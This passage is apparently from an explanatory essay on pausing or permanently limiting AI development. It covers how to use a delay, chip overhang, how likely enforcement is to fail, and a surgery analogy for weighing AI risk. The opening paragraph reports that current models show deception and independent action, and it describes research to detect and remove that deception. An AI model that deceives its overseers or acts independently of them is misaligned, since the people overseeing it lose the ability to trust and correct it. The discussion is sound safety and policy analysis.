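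People should use a delay for work they could not have done before. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were too weak to show the kinds of deception and independent action that worry researchers now. Today's models do show these behaviors, so he thinks studying the models for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. For example, researchers could look inside a model for signs of deception, or change its training and see whether the deception disappears. Mohseni adds that people need time to develop ways to verify alignment, enforce an AI's commitments and give AIs goals they can fully satisfy with limited resources.

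Some of the time should go to preserving the advantages. Governments could train inspectors, repair critical software and agree on who may order a data center to shut down. Amodei points out that the public also needs time to decide how people should use AI. These preparations would help even if alignment research went slowly.

Nobody knows how long a delay alignment research would need. If researchers had a 10% chance of solving alignment each year, two years would give them a 19% chance and 20 years an 88% chance. But the limit on AI could also fail. If it had a 5% chance of failing each year, researchers would solve alignment before it failed about two times in three. Halving the chance of failure would raise this to about four in five, so governments should invest in enforcement as well as research.

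A delay can also make the period afterward more dangerous. If the stock of chips kept growing 3.3-fold a year during a two-year pause in training, developers would have about 11 times as many chips at the end of the pause as at the start. They could then make a larger jump than they would have without it. Governments could avoid this by limiting chip production too, or by raising the training limit in small steps and testing the models at each step.

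Advocates and critics of a pause disagree about what should happen when it ends. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, one reader complains that the essay treats a pause as a temporary measure by a few countries, when supporters want a stop-gap until stronger international rules are ready. Another reader sees no difference between the two, but they would differ if the rules took longer than planned, because a pause with a fixed end date would expire before anything replaced it, while a stop-gap would continue.

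### If alignment never comes

If nobody can ever align AI, the limit has to be permanent. A rule with a 5% chance of failing each year has only an 8% chance of lasting 50 years. For a 90% chance of lasting a century, its chance of failing each year could be at most about one in 1,000. It would have to survive wars, economic crises and changes of government in every country that could build the forbidden systems. People would also have to keep lowering the limit on computation, or prevent discoveries that let developers build those systems with less of it.

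Researchers may never prove that alignment is impossible, so some would keep claiming to have solved it, and some authority would have to judge their claims. If each false claim had a 5% chance of convincing the authority, 20 such claims would have a 64% chance of ending the limit by mistake. The authority could demand stronger evidence, but this would also delay a real solution if alignment turned out to be possible.

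Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The first two arguments depend heavily on the third. If nobody can align AI, an authoritarian state that builds it first will not control it for long. But the state may wrongly believe it can control AI, so its rivals would still have reason to fear what it might do.

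A permanent limit may be more feasible if it lets people keep today's models and narrow tools, as the draft treaty would. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI. If passed, it would show that a major government was willing to accept a lasting limit, but an American law alone could not stop developers in other countries.

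Others argue that a permanent limit could be worse than the risk it prevents. People already die of diseases that advanced AI might cure, so going without it is also dangerous. On this view, humanity resembles a patient with serious heart disease who must decide whether to have risky surgery. Suppose the patient will live 20 more years without surgery and 60 if it succeeds, but will die at once if it fails. With a 50% chance of success, surgery gives an expected 30 years, so it looks better than the 20 years without it.

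But the same comparison can support waiting. If two more years of research would raise the chance of success to 80%, and the patient would survive the wait, waiting gives an expected 50 years. If the chance is only 10% and will never improve, surgery gives an expected six years, and the patient should refuse it. A world in which nobody can align AI is more like this last case, unless misaligned AI would usually leave people unharmed. The comparison also counts only the patient's own life. Human extinction would prevent all future generations from living, so people who care about them should demand much better odds than a patient would.
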